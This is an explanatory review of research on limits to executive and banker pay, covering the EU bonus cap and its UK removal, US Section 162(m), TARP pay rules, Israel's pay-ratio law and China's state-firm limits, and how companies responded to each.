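*How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned participants to three kinds of bonus. One group earned a share of any positive return. A second earned the same share up to a maximum. The third earned an uncapped share but lost it if the investment failed in the following period, which imitates malus. Before this, everyone had invested a hypothetical inheritance of their own, which measured their ordinary appetite for risk.

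People in the uncapped group took more risk with the bank's money than they had with their own. The cap and malus groups chose high-risk assets less often than the uncapped group. The researchers then announced that they would pay a bonus only if the return reached a high target. All three groups moved towards high-risk assets, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. This matches the table above, where a gamble becomes attractive when the safe choice can't earn a bonus.

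The cap also seems to have reduced effort. In one task, participants could reveal an extra investment option for each sum they solved. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues report in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* that nearly 20% of the capped group did not attempt any sums, compared with 9% of the uncapped group and 7% of the malus group. If capped bankers put less work into finding and checking investments, a bank could end up with worse risks even if its staff avoid the most obvious gambles.

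In the second experiment, Harris, Tanaka and Soane (2020) used 253 participants to test the effect of competition between colleagues. The cap and malus both reduced risk-taking when the bonus depended only on a person's own results. Participants took more risk when the bonus depended on beating their peers, and the cap and malus then made much less difference. They took less risk when they could earn a bonus only if their team avoided a loss.

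The stakes were small in both experiments, and no participant's career was at risk. The cap was also stricter than the EU's. In the second experiment it limited total bonus and total pay as well as the ratio between them, so a higher salary could not make up for a lost bonus. The experiments therefore support Hakenes and Schnabel's claim that limiting the reward for a gamble discourages gambling. They offer much less support for a rule that does not limit salaries, and they suggest that the effect of even a strict cap depends on how the employer sets targets below it.

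### What happened when the UK removed its cap

The UK provided a different kind of test when its two financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), removed the cap from 31 October 2023. They argued that it had pushed up salaries and allowances, which banks can't cut in a downturn or reclaim after misconduct. One respondent to their consultation wanted them to instead stop banks from using role-based allowances. The regulators kept the other main rules. Banks still had to defer at least 40% of a material risk taker's bonus, or 60% for some senior or highly paid people, for at least four years, pay at least half of the bonus in shares or similar instruments, and apply malus and clawback.

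*Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) compares UK banks with EU banks, which remained under the cap, from 2021 to 2025. It looks for changes after September 2022, when the UK government announced its plan to remove the cap, and after October 2023, when regulators removed it. Several of its measures come from market prices. Beta measures systematic risk. If a bank's beta is 1.5, its shares tend to rise or fall by 1.5% when the market rises or falls by 1%. A credit default swap insures a lender against the bank's default, so its price reflects how likely investors think a default is. Tail risk is the risk of rare, very large losses, estimated here from a share's worst days.

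| Measure | Change at UK banks relative to EU banks after removal |
|---|---|
| Total pay per top manager | Up about 19% |
| Variable pay per top manager | Up about 32% |
| Fixed pay per top manager | Down about 15% |
| Beta | Up about 0.2 |
| Leverage (liabilities as a share of assets) | Up |
| Return on equity | Down 2.6 percentage points |
| Tail risk and default-swap prices | No significant change |
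| Share returns | No significant change |

Top managers' pay shifted back from salary to bonuses, and their total pay rose. An October 2025 summary of the study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value*, reported a rise in total pay of about 17% and no change in fixed pay, so the cut in salaries appears only in the later version of the study. The shift towards bonuses was about twice as large at banks that had relied most on variable pay in 2013. The balance between bonus and salary hardly changed for material risk takers below senior management, a group that includes many traders.

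The rise in total pay fits Thanassoulis's account of competition. If the cap had been restraining the bidding for senior people, removing it would raise banks' costs, which could explain why shareholders gained nothing. De Angelis and colleagues support this with evidence from 2014, when pay per employee fell relative to US banks by about 10% in the UK and 19% in the rest of the EU. But by their own figures, average bonuses at EU banks outside the UK were already well below 100% of fixed pay before the cap. The cap hardly restricted those banks, so it is unlikely to have caused the larger fall, and something else was probably reducing pay in Europe at the time. Its weak effect on those banks is also another reason why Colonnello and colleagues found so little effect on risk.

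The rise in beta is the best evidence so far that a cap on bonuses restrains some kind of risk. De Angelis and colleagues' explanation is that steeper bonuses give managers a reason to take more risk, but managers prefer exposure to the whole market because they can offset it in their own portfolios by trading a market index. They have no equally simple way to offset risk specific to the bank. The explanation therefore predicts no rise in bank-specific risk, and UK banks showed none.

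This evidence calls for caution, however. The market measures rest on six listed UK banks and 27 in the EU. The cap's removal was first announced in the "mini-budget" of September 2022, a package of tax cuts that threw British markets into turmoil. UK banks' betas were about 0.3 above their earlier level in the following year but only 0.2 above it after the actual removal, so the increase was largest before banks could exceed the cap. De Angelis and colleagues reply that managers may have acted in anticipation, and that the turmoil was too brief to explain a lasting change. They also found that the result holds if UK and EU banks would have diverged anyway, but they allowed for a divergence only a tenth as large as the largest one seen before the announcement.

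The finding that tail risk has not risen is also provisional. Default-swap prices for UK banks began to drift upwards in early 2025, though the evidence is weak, and loans made under new incentives can take years to fail. Stricter capital and liquidity rules since the financial crisis may now limit dangerous bets however bankers are paid. If so, a cap could have reduced risk in 2007 but have little effect today.

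### Deferral, malus and clawback

British regulators had long preferred rules on when bankers keep their bonuses to rules on how large the bonuses are. In 2014 they opposed the cap and relied on deferral and clawback instead (World Economic Forum, 2014). These rules preserve the reward for good work but make bankers wait to see whether the profits were real. UK banks withheld £290 million in unpaid bonuses through malus in 2014 (Tanaka and Thanassoulis, 2017). Clawback has been rarer, because it means getting back money that people already have.

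Shareholders who want risk can work around these rules too. Thanassoulis and Tanaka give an example in which an executive chooses between a safe project and a risky one that has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the bank. The risky project would make the bank worth 100 today, partly because investors expect a rescue, and the regulator wants the executive to choose it only if the safe project would make the bank worth less than 90. Suppose pay is proportional to the bank's value and the bank reclaims all of it after a failure. The executive then expects to keep 90% of the pay for the risky project, so prefers the safe project whenever it would make the bank worth more than 90, as the regulator intends.

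Shareholders prefer the risky project even when the safe one is worth 95. They can get the executive to choose it by making pay rise faster than the bank's value. If pay rises with the cube of the value, the safe project pays only 86% of what the risky one does. The executive expects to keep 90% of the higher amount, so they choose the risky project. The bank can scale down the whole pay schedule so that it costs no more on average. Share options have a similar effect.

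Thanassoulis and Tanaka propose combining clawback with a limit on how steeply pay can rise with the bank's value. In the example, pay could grow by at most 11% when the bank's value grows by 10%. The right limit depends on each bank's debts and its chances of failure and rescue, which regulators can only estimate. Banks could also encourage risk through promotions, or by dismissing executives who miss a profit target.

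In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, making managers liable for losses can increase risk. Shareholders choose when the penalty applies, and they impose it after a moderate year. This makes moderate results less attractive to managers and lets shareholders recover part of what they pay in bonuses, so it costs shareholders less to induce gambling. The result doesn't directly apply to rules that penalize managers for failure or misconduct, because shareholders can't move those penalties to a moderate year.

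Evidence from banks is no more conclusive for deferral than for the cap. In 2010 the UK began requiring banks to defer part of bonuses for at least three years. A 2016 draft by Kleymenova and Tuna, *Regulation of Executive Compensation*, found that UK banks then deferred more pay and reduced risk. According to De Angelis and colleagues' summary of the version published in 2021, UK banks' contribution to systemic risk fell relative to other UK firms, but not relative to banks in the EU or the US. The fall relative to other UK firms could be due to anything that made banks safer after the crisis, including tighter capital rules. EU banks are a poor control group because they came under similar deferral rules in 2011, so the lack of a difference between UK and EU banks could mean that deferral worked in both places or in neither.

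The UK has since relaxed deferral as well. From 16 October 2025, the PRA and FCA (2025) cut the longest wait for senior bankers to receive their full bonuses from eight years to four, and allowed part-payment from the first year. The requirement to defer 60% used to apply to the whole of any bonus over £660,000, and now applies only to the part above that threshold. For a £1 million bonus, the 60% rate now covers £340,000 instead of the full amount. The regulators expect four years to be long enough for most problems to surface, and hope that banks will move more pay out of salaries and into bonuses that they can still cancel.

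More of a banker's pay is now at risk, but for a shorter time. This favours safety if bad decisions usually come to light within four years, and works against it if they take longer, as a poor long-term loan may. The shorter deferral will also make the effect of removing the cap harder to isolate. It came in time for the 2025 pay round, and bankers value a bonus more when it arrives sooner, so it may explain some of the recent shift from salary to bonus.

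## What happened when US tax law limited deductions for executive pay?

Companies normally deduct what they pay their staff from their taxable profits. In 1993, two decades before the EU capped bankers' bonuses, the US Congress limited this deduction for executives. Under Section 162(m) of the tax code, a public company could deduct no more than $1 million a year for its chief executive and for each of its next four highest-paid officers. The limit covered salaries but not pay that depended on performance, such as bonuses. At the time, $1 million was roughly the median total pay of a large company's chief executive, according to the NBER research summary *Does the Tax Code Influence CEO Compensation?* (2000).

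Congress was responding to two complaints described in *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance* (Doran, 2022): that executives earned too much compared with their workers, and that they earned it however badly the company did. The exemption dealt only with the second complaint. A company that linked pay to results could pay its executives as much as before and keep all its deductions.

### The price of salary and the price of options

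From 1993 the top corporate tax rate was 35%, so a dollar of deductible pay cost shareholders 65 cents after tax, while a dollar of salary above the limit cost them the full dollar. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Revenue Consequences of 162(m)* also counts the executive's income tax, and puts the cost of one more dollar of take-home salary above the limit at $2.56 of company revenue. That figure implies an income tax rate of about 40%. At that rate, the same take-home dollar would cost $1.67 of revenue if the company could deduct the pay.

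A stock option is the right to buy the company's shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the shares rise from $50 to $70, the executive gains $20 on each share. The company could deduct that $20 in the year the executive exercised the option, so a dollar of option gains cost it 65 cents after tax, the same as a dollar of qualifying bonus.

Options are risky, so an executive may value a dollar of options at less than a dollar of salary. Suppose an executive with a $1.5 million salary values options at 80 cents on the dollar. To replace the top $500,000 of that salary, the company would have to grant options worth $625,000.

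| | Amount the executive would accept | After-tax cost with the exemption | After-tax cost without the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary above the limit | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Stock options | $625,000 | $406,250 | $625,000 |

With the exemption, the company saves $93,750 by switching to options, and the executive's total pay rises by $125,000. The leakage rate is 1.25, so a limit meant to restrain pay has increased it. Switching saves the company money whenever the executive values a dollar of options at more than 65 cents. Without the exemption, the company is better off paying the salary, unless it wants the incentive that options provide.

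For a bonus to qualify for the exemption, a committee of outside directors had to set goals in advance and certify that the executive had met them, and shareholders had to approve the terms. But the goals could be undemanding. Doran points out that Treasury regulations accepted a goal of keeping results where they were or of limiting losses.

Stock options qualified even more easily. They qualified if shareholders had approved the plan and the exercise price was at least the market price on the grant date, because the executive would then gain only if the shares rose. But shares can rise with the whole market, so an executive whose company lagged behind its competitors could still gain in a boom. Restricted stock, which executives typically receive for staying a few years, generally did not qualify, although its value also depends on the share price.

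### Salaries, options and total pay after 1993

Some companies changed salaries because of the rule. In *Pay for Performance?* (2001), Perry and Zenner identified 25 companies that cut salaries from above $1 million to below it, and 23 of them gave Section 162(m) as the reason. In *Regulating Executive Pay* (2000), Rose and Wolfram studied nearly 1,400 public companies and found salaries bunching near the limit. Harris and Livingstone (2002) found that companies paying their chief executives less than $1 million raised those executives' cash pay, perhaps because the limit had become a benchmark for an acceptable salary.

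The average effect on salaries was small. Hall and Liebman (2000), in *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, report that from 1993 to 1998 the median executive with a salary under $500,000 got raises of 8.5% a year, while the median executive above $1 million got none. High salaries were already growing more slowly before the rule, which explains most of that gap. After adjusting for this, Hall and Liebman estimated that the rule slowed the growth of a $1 million salary by about 0.6 percentage points a year compared with a $500,000 salary. The adjustment relied on only one year of data from before the rule, and only 35 of the 3,137 executives they followed throughout started with salaries above $1 million.

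The limit did not bring total pay down. In Hall and Liebman's figures, other pay made up for the slower salary growth among top executives as a whole, and more than made up for it among chief executives. Rose and Wolfram also found little effect on total pay. Both results are compatible with a small initial reduction and a leakage rate of one or more.

Early studies disagree about whether the rule tied pay more closely to performance, as Congress had wanted. Perry and Zenner found that bonuses and total pay became more sensitive to stock returns. Rose and Wolfram found no evidence of such a change at the companies the limit was likely to affect. Executives' wealth at large companies was becoming much more sensitive to share prices anyway, so the answer depends heavily on how researchers separate the rule's effect from that trend.

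The boom in stock options began too early for the exemption to have started it, though critics have often blamed the exemption. Between 1980 and 1994, the first year the limit applied, options' share of the median chief executive's pay rose by 23 percentage points. By 2000, options made up more than half of chief executives' pay at the largest companies, and several scholars whom Doran cites attribute much of the growth in the 1990s to the exemption.

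Hall and Liebman suggest that pressure from large institutional investors mattered more. Companies with more shares held by these investors used more options, though by Hall and Liebman's estimate this explains only about 6 of the 23 points. Accounting rules also contributed, because companies didn't have to record most options as an expense. Many companies also granted the same number of options each year, so the value of the grants rose with share prices. The exemption may have added to the growth after 1994, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause.

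Hall and Liebman also calculated that options had a tax advantage over cash of only about $4 per $100. They assumed that the company could deduct both, which is true for most salaries, but the figure greatly understates the advantage over salary above $1 million. Frydman and Molloy (2011), in *Does Tax Policy Affect Executive Compensation?*, found that executive pay had responded little to taxes since the 1980s, but noted that the tax differences between forms of pay had been small in that period. Their finding is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to a large difference.

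Many companies paid above the limit and lost the deduction. The U.S. Treasury Department counted 725 public companies that did so in 2005 and 1,185 in 2013, about 27% of the total. Over those nine years, they paid top executives $22.5 billion that they could not deduct. Three-quarters of the companies that went over the limit did so in more than one year, so they probably didn't do it by accident. Congress had not adjusted the $1 million limit for inflation, but the Treasury found that inflation accounted for only a small part of the growth.

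### Removing the exemption

In 2017 the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act removed the exemption for performance pay, which made it possible to test how much of that pay had depended on the exemption. From 2018 the $1 million limit applied to all pay, except under binding contracts signed by 2 November 2017. The act also cut the corporate tax rate to 21%. A company now had to earn $1.27 before tax to pay a dollar above the limit, whatever form the pay took. Before the change, it had needed $1 for qualifying performance pay and $1.54 for salary.

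Netflix responded almost at once, announcing in December 2017 that it would replace its top executives' cash bonuses with salary. Ted Sarandos, then its head of content, had a salary of exactly $1 million and a target bonus of $9 million in 2017, and a salary of $12 million in 2018. Netflix seems to have used bonuses largely to keep the deduction, and it moved the money back to salary when the deduction ended. The first systematic study found no sign of this shift at other companies.

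The new limit applied to financial years beginning in 2018 or later, so a company whose year started in January faced it months before one whose year started in autumn. De Simone, McClure and Stomberg (2019), in *Examining the Immediate Effects of Recent Tax Law Changes*, used this difference in timing to compare companies that already faced the limit with companies that did not yet. They found no difference in total pay, the mix of pay or the sensitivity of pay to performance.

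De Simone and colleagues made two further comparisons to check whether boards needed more time to change pay, or were waiting to learn which old contracts would keep their deductions. Congress had already removed the exemption for health insurers in 2013, as it had earlier for bailed-out firms, and executive pay at insurers had not changed relative to pay at other companies. Chief executives hired in 2018 had no old contracts to protect, and their mix of pay was no different from their predecessors'.

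Albuquerque, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *When the Tax Break Breaks*, reached a different result with data running to 2021. They made three comparisons:

| Comparison | Change in chief executives' performance pay | Change in their total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that had paid their chief executive a lot of performance pay, against companies that had paid less | 38–42% lower | 17–23% lower |
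| The same, but measuring chief executives' pay against that of executives below the top five in the same company | 33% lower | 14.5% lower |
| US companies, against similar foreign companies | Significantly lower | Not given here |

In the comparison with foreign companies, performance pay also fell as a share of the total, while other pay did not change significantly.

These are relative changes, because pay rose almost everywhere in those years. Total pay rose by 15–24% at the companies with the most to lose and by 32–46% at the others. Other forms of pay did not rise to make up the difference, so Netflix was not typical. Turnover among chief executives rose only at companies whose shares had done well. The yearly chance of a departure at those companies was 2.5 percentage points higher than at the comparison companies, against an average of about 10%. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest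 that some companies could no longer afford their most able chief executives.

The length of the data doesn't explain the disagreement with De Simone and colleagues. When Albuquerque and colleagues used only one year on each side of the reform, they still found an effect on performance pay, though a smaller one. The studies differ more in how they compare companies than in the periods they cover. De Simone and colleagues compared companies by when the limit reached them. That method would have missed a response if boards everywhere had adjusted as soon as Congress acted. However, De Simone and colleagues also looked at the early group alone and found no change. Albuquerque and colleagues compared companies by how much performance pay they had at stake, which gives a better chance of detecting a response.

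Their method has its own weakness, because companies that paid unusually large performance awards in 2015–2017 would probably have drifted back towards the average even without a reform. Comparing chief executives with colleagues in the same company doesn't solve this, because companies were sorted by their chief executives' pay. The two placebo tests, one sorting companies at random and the other looking at ordinary employees' options, don't solve it either. The comparison with foreign companies avoids the problem, but it includes only 203 of them, and pay abroad may have changed differently for other reasons.

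A less serious worry is that companies changed only the label, because they no longer had a reason to describe awards as performance-based. But the results were similar in a second database, with a measure that counted all stock and options as performance pay.

Taken together, the three comparisons show that the exemption had probably been supporting some performance pay. But a fall of a third is a large response to a cost increase of about a quarter, especially when so many companies had been willing to lose deductions before, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

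Albuquerque and colleagues found that companies reduced long-term and share-price-based awards more than short-term and accounting-based ones, even though a House committee had justified the repeal partly by arguing that performance pay made executives focus on quarterly results.

### Moving pay to another year

The original rule's second gap was that it covered only people who were still top officers at the end of the year. Doran thinks this was probably a drafting oversight. Johnson and Porter explain in *How Firms Responded to the New Tax Law* that a company could therefore keep its deduction either by making pay performance-based or by deferring it. A company that owed an executive $10 million could pay it after the executive retired and deduct all of it.

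The 2017 law closed this route with a rule known as "once covered, always covered". Anyone who has been a covered officer in a year after 2016 stays covered, even after death, according to The Tax Adviser's *Executive compensation and changes to Sec. 162(m)*. Plante Moran's *IRC 162(m) changes in compensation deductibility will affect tax returns* (2026) gives the example of a chief executive who becomes a consultant or joins the board. Pay in the new role still counts toward the limit. But the limit applies to each year separately, so a company can still deduct a full $10 million by spreading it evenly over ten years of retirement, if it pays the person nothing else.

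Executives can also change when they receive income. The top personal income tax rate rose from 31% in 1992 to 39.6% in 1993, so an executive who took a $1 million option gain in 1992 instead of 1993 saved $86,000. Austan Goolsbee, in *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (2000), argued that executives did this on a very large scale. The press reported at the time that Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, was among them.

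Hall and Liebman reproduced Goolsbee's result and then questioned it. In their sample, the average chief executive's option gains rose from $547,000 in 1991 to $1.25 million in 1992. But share prices had jumped in 1991, and the average executive's options were worth $4.55 million at the start of 1992, up from $2.69 million a year earlier. If executives had cashed in about 20% of that value, as they did in 1991, their average gains would still have risen to roughly $930,000, which accounts for a little over half of the increase.

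The rest could be a response to tax, or to further rises in share prices during 1992. Once Hall and Liebman adjusted for stock returns, the tax effect disappeared. They also found no similar shifting around the tax cuts of 1981 and 1986, but these are weaker tests because executives must delay their gains to benefit from a tax cut, and options expire. The proportion cashed in did fall to 17% in 1993 and 7% in 1994, as one would expect if executives had brought gains forward. Some probably did, but they shifted much less than the 1992 peak alone suggests.

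The evidence from 2017 is more direct, though anecdotal. Cathay General Bancorp, a bank holding company, told shareholders that it had paid part of its planned long-term awards as bonuses that year to increase its tax deductions.

### The tax on golden parachutes

An earlier tax rule is often cited as a limit that backfired. In 1984 Congress tried to discourage golden parachutes, large payments to executives when another company takes over their employer. Under Section 280G and a companion provision, a payment triggers penalties if it reaches three times the executive's average annual taxable pay over the previous five years. The company then can't deduct the part of the payment above one year's average pay, and the executive owes a 20% surtax on that part.

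In Doran's example, an executive with average pay of $10 million receives $30 million. The penalties apply to $20 million of it, so the surtax is $4 million. At a corporate tax rate of 35%, the lost deduction costs the company another $7 million. A payment of $29.9 million would have avoided both penalties. Some contracts therefore set the payment at 299% of average pay.

Other companies promised to cover the surtax, an arrangement called a gross-up. This is expensive because the extra payment is subject to both income tax and the surtax. At a 40% income tax rate, the company in the example would have to pay $40 million to leave the executive with as much after tax as $30 million would have without the surtax. By 1999 most golden parachute agreements included a gross-up, according to work by Murphy that Doran cites. Many companies that had never offered golden parachutes also introduced them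 after 1984.

The tax clearly caused the gross-ups, since without a surtax there would have been nothing to cover. Its role in the spread of golden parachutes is less certain. Boards may have taken the threshold to mean that anything just under three times pay was acceptable. But takeovers were also common in the 1980s, which gave executives a reason to ask for protection regardless of the tax rules. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the tax from that of the takeovers.

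Murphy and Jensen (2018), in *The Politics of Pay*, argue from a long history of such rules that regulations cover narrow parts of pay, so companies change the less regulated parts. They also argue that governments should stop trying to fix executive pay. Their account of how companies respond fits the evidence on Section 162(m) well. Their further claim that regulation has raised pay overall is harder to establish, because pay rose for many other reasons.

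### Exemptions and broader limits

Companies can move pay into exempt forms without penalty. In 1993 the exempt forms were performance pay and deferred pay, and companies used both. A smaller change in 2007 is a clearer example. The tax authorities ruled that the limit no longer covered chief financial officers because disclosure rules had changed. Balsam, Evans and Yurko (2019) found that companies then raised these officers' fixed pay.

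When a limit covers more kinds of pay, companies have fewer exempt kinds to switch to. After 2017, they no longer saved tax by swapping salary for options, and Albuquerque and colleagues found that total pay grew more slowly, without a matching rise in salaries. Early studies of the 1993 rule had found no such slowdown. The studies used different methods, so comparing the sizes of the two effects is risky, but the contrast is what one would expect from closing an exemption.

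A broad limit can still fail if companies would rather pay the extra tax than cut pay. In 2014, Austria stopped companies from deducting executive pay above €500,000, with no exemption for performance pay, and Bornemann, Jacob and Sailer found no meaningful effect on how much executives earned. Doran objects that in such cases the extra tax falls on shareholders and ordinary workers, the people the limit was meant to protect. He wrote in 2022, before there was evidence that US pay had responded, but his objection still applies to every company that keeps paying above the limit.

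Congress has since widened the limit again, to cover each company's next five highest-paid employees as well, for tax years beginning after 31 December 2026. But The Tax Adviser notes that the "once covered, always covered" rule does not appear to apply to these five. If a company defers their pay until they have left the group, it may be able to deduct the full amount.

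## Do limits on total pay leave fewer ways around them?

A limit on the whole pay package should be harder to avoid than a limit on one part. Since 2009, the United States has tried something like this at companies it had bailed out, Israel at banks and insurers, and China at firms owned by its central government. Each limit left something out, which affected how companies and executives responded.

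### Bailed-out companies in the United States

In October 2008 the US Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) to rescue financial firms, and the government later used it for carmakers too. Several recipients then paid billions of dollars in bonuses for 2008. In February 2009 President Obama announced a $500,000 limit on cash salaries for top executives at the companies that had needed the most help. Companies could still pay them more in stock, which the executives couldn't cash in until the company had repaid its aid.

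SIGTARP's *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation of Companies Receiving Exceptional Assistance* (2012), a report by the program's inspector general, points out that neither the law Congress passed that month nor the Treasury's rules contained the $500,000 figure. Congress instead limited bonuses for the highest-paid employees to restricted stock worth no more than a third of their total pay.

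The Treasury appointed a Special Master, Kenneth Feinberg, to set pay for the 25 highest-paid people at each of seven companies, including AIG, Citigroup, Bank of America and General Motors. Feinberg first set each person's total pay, generally at no more than the median for similar jobs elsewhere. He then set the cash salary, capped at $500,000 unless the company showed good cause for more. The rest came as restricted stock, up to the legal limit of a third of total pay, and as "stock salary". Executives earned stock salary every payday but generally could not cash it in for two years, and then only in three yearly instalments.

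Stock salary did not count as a bonus, so the limit of one third did not apply to it. In 2009 Feinberg approved $9.5 million for the chief executive of Ally, the former finance arm of General Motors, with $950,000 in cash, $5.4 million in stock salary and $3.1 million in restricted stock, which was almost exactly a third of the total. From 2009 to 2011 his office approved packages of at least $5 million for 49 people. It allowed cash salaries above $500,000 for 10 people in 2009 and for 22 in each of the next two years. Some cash salaries rose because of the limit. Certain Citigroup employees had earned salaries of about $200,000 and large cash bonuses, and Feinberg's office raised their salaries because it expected them to leave if the rest of their pay came only in stock.

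The limits had some effect. Feinberg found the first pay proposals from six of the seven companies excessive, and he moved much of the pay from cash into stock that executives had to hold. But the ceiling on total pay was open to negotiation. Feinberg's most important goal was to get the companies to repay the government, so he needed them to do well, and they kept warning him that their best people would leave. SIGTARP concluded that under this constraint he could not effectively rein in excessive pay.

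### Repaying aid to escape the limits

The companies could also leave Feinberg's authority by repaying their exceptional aid. Bank of America and Citigroup did so in December 2009, less than two months after his first decisions. A former Bank of America executive told SIGTARP that the company had done everything possible to escape the pay rules. Citigroup escaped them while the government still held its common stock, and a member of the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010) complained about this.

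Pay rose after the exit. At Citigroup, Feinberg had approved $39.5 million in restricted stock for 21 people, and 15 executives later shared $50 million in stock bonuses. At Bank of America, 13 people had received $19.3 million in restricted stock, and four executives later received $35.7 million in long-term awards. These figures overstate the increase for any one person because the later groups were smaller and more senior.

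Other banks show a similar pattern. In *Escaping TARP*, Wilson and Wu (2012) found that banks whose chief executives had earned a lot in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave the program early. The same was true of larger banks and those with more capital and fewer troubled loans, which could best afford to repay, so pay was probably one motive among several.

Early repayment returned money to taxpayers, but it could also make banks less safe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators bent TARP rules*, which reported on another audit by the inspector general, regulators relaxed their conditions so that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC could repay early, and so missed a chance to make the banks strengthen their finances. The banks had pushed for easier conditions partly to avoid the pay limits, which had therefore given them a reason to resist capital rules.

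### Israel's limit on total pay

Israel's law of March 2016 limits an executive's total pay at banks, insurers and asset managers to 35 times that of the company's lowest-paid worker. Total pay includes salary, bonuses, shares, deferred pay and other benefits, but not retirement contributions. Outsourcing the lowest-paid jobs doesn't raise the limit, because subcontractors' staff count as workers, but paying those workers more does. If the lowest pay is 72,000 shekels a year, a raise of 8,000 lifts the limit by 280,000.

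In practice the ceiling was about 2.5 million shekels, or $660,000. Before the law, the highest-paid executive at a covered firm had earned 4.8 million shekels on average. *Effectiveness of Executive Compensation Cap Law* (Graham Rozen, 2024), a Bank of Israel paper, compares 17 affected firms with 19 other financial firms from 2013 to 2019. After the law, pay fell by 27% for executives who had earned more than the limit and rose by 5% for the comparison group. Pay had already been falling before the law, by 20% in the first group and 12% in the second, so the law may not explain the whole gap. Deputy chief executives' pay at the affected firms rose by 7%, which suggests that some of the money went to people below the ceiling.

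The law also gave economists a way to test whether executives had been earning more than they were worth to shareholders. A forced pay cut should lower a company's value if boards pay only what it takes to attract and motivate good executives, and raise it if executives use their influence over boards to get more than that. In *Do Executive Compensation Contracts Maximize Firm Value?*, Abudy, Amiram and colleagues (2020) looked at share prices around 16 March 2016, when a parliamentary committee unanimously approved the law. The committee unexpectedly added the strict ceiling at that meeting, whereas earlier drafts had only restricted tax deductions.

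They calculated abnormal returns over the three days around the vote. An abnormal return is the part of a share's movement that the market's movement does not explain.

| Group | Number of firms | Abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|
| All firms under the law | 20 | 1.82% |
| Firms under the law that paid more than the limit | 17 | 2.05% |
| Firms under the law that already paid less | 3 | 0.53%, not significant |
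| Financial firms outside the law | 8 | 0.66%, not significant |

The covered firms gained 1,332 million shekels in value. Abudy and colleagues estimated that the future savings on top executives' pay were worth 1,167 million shekels at the time of the vote. Investors therefore seem to have expected executives to do much the same work for less money.

A share-price reaction shows how much investors expect shareholders to gain, but not why. Suppose two banks each pay an executive 5 million shekels because the other would offer the same. If a law limits both to 2.5 million, each bank halves that cost and keeps its executive. Both share prices rise, even though neither board had paid more than the market rate. Thanassoulis similarly argues that banks bid up each other's pay.

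Abudy and colleagues reply that executives could still move to companies outside the law, and that share prices rose more where boards looked weak. The gain was 2.83% at firms where many directors sat on three or more boards, and a statistically insignificant 0.81% at the rest. But they acknowledge that better-governed firms may have paid less to begin with, and so had less to save. With only 20 firms split into two groups, the comparison can't show which explanation is right. The rise in share prices is good evidence that investors did not expect the limit to hurt shareholders, but weaker evidence that executives had been exploiting them.

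Later performance fits this cautious reading. In the first three years under the law, Graham Rozen found no fall in share performance and no change in risk relative to other firms, though return on equity did fall. Shares in covered firms outperformed others whether or not the firms had paid above the limit. If lower executive pay had caused the improvement, firms that had paid above the limit should have improved more, so something else probably raised these share prices.

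### Perks and diversion in China

China's government limited executive pay at centrally owned state firms in September 2009. Graham Rozen describes the rule as setting basic salary at 5 to 7.5 times the average wage of those firms' employees in the previous year, which makes it narrower than Israel's. According to Rubin's (2019) discussion slides on *Restricting CEO Pay Backfires*, private companies and firms owned by local governments were exempt, which gave researchers a comparison group.

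*Restricting CEO pay backfires* (Bae, Gong and Tong, 2024) found that chief executives under the rule took a significant pay cut relative to those at exempt firms. The working-paper version reports that they responded by consuming more perks and siphoning off company resources for themselves. The firms' performance then declined.

Diverting money in these ways can cost a company far more than it saves in salary. A chief executive who loses 1 million yuan in pay might make it up by steering contracts to a relative's business at inflated prices. If the executive receives a fifth of the overpayment, the company has to overpay by 5 million yuan for the executive to recover the 1 million. The company then loses five times what it saved, even though the executive's leakage rate is only one. Diversion on this scale could help explain how a limit on one person's pay might affect a large firm's results.

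Tong, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Do all CEO pay regulations hurt firm performance?*, also studied Chinese state firms but found that performance need not fall if the government restricts perks and the diversion of company money along with pay. The harm in the first study may then have come less from lower pay than from weak control over company money.

Israel's law counts benefits as pay, so an official perk reduces how much other pay an executive can receive under the limit. But the Israeli pay figures come from companies' own disclosures, so they would miss anything executives took without reporting it.

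### Old contracts and new employers

Executives with older contracts could keep payments that a new limit would have ruled out. The American law exempted bonuses promised in contracts signed by 11 February 2009. In 2010, Feinberg's office approved about $101 million in pay for AIG's top group, and 18 of the group's 23 members stood to receive a further $36 million under such contracts. In Israel, the High Court protected bank executives' existing rights. Partly for this reason, almost half of the top executives at covered firms still earned between 2.5 and 4 million shekels after the law took effect, according to *Unintended Consequences of Executive Compensation Restriction* (Graham Rozen, 2026). Exemptions like these mostly delay a limit, since old contracts eventually run out.

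An executive can also draw pay from an employer that the limit doesn't cover. Sergio Marchionne ran both Chrysler and Fiat in 2009. Chrysler paid him no cash salary, but Fiat, over which Feinberg had no authority, paid him about €4.8 million. The Israeli law counts pay from other companies in the same group, but exempts foreign subsidiaries and some other businesses, such as underwriting. A deputy chief executive of Bank Leumi resigned in April 2016 and stayed on as chairman of the bank's exempt investment-banking subsidiary. The head of another financial firm left to start an underwriting business, citing the pay limit.

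It is less clear how many people left because of the limits. Feinberg told Congress that 85% of the executives whose pay he had set were still in place a year later. SIGTARP objected that this figure excluded Citigroup and Bank of America, and anyone who had left before Feinberg's first decisions. By the time of those decisions, AIG's top group had shrunk from 25 to 13, and five of the 13 were gone by 2010. AIG was also in deep trouble, which gave people other reasons to leave.

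The two Israeli studies measured executive turnover differently, so they can both be right even though they seem to disagree. Abudy and colleagues counted announced departures of all executives, without a comparison group, and found 84 in the three years before the law and 35 in the three and a half years after it. Graham Rozen's 2024 paper found that turnover of chief executives rose at affected firms relative to others, partly because turnover fell at the other firms.

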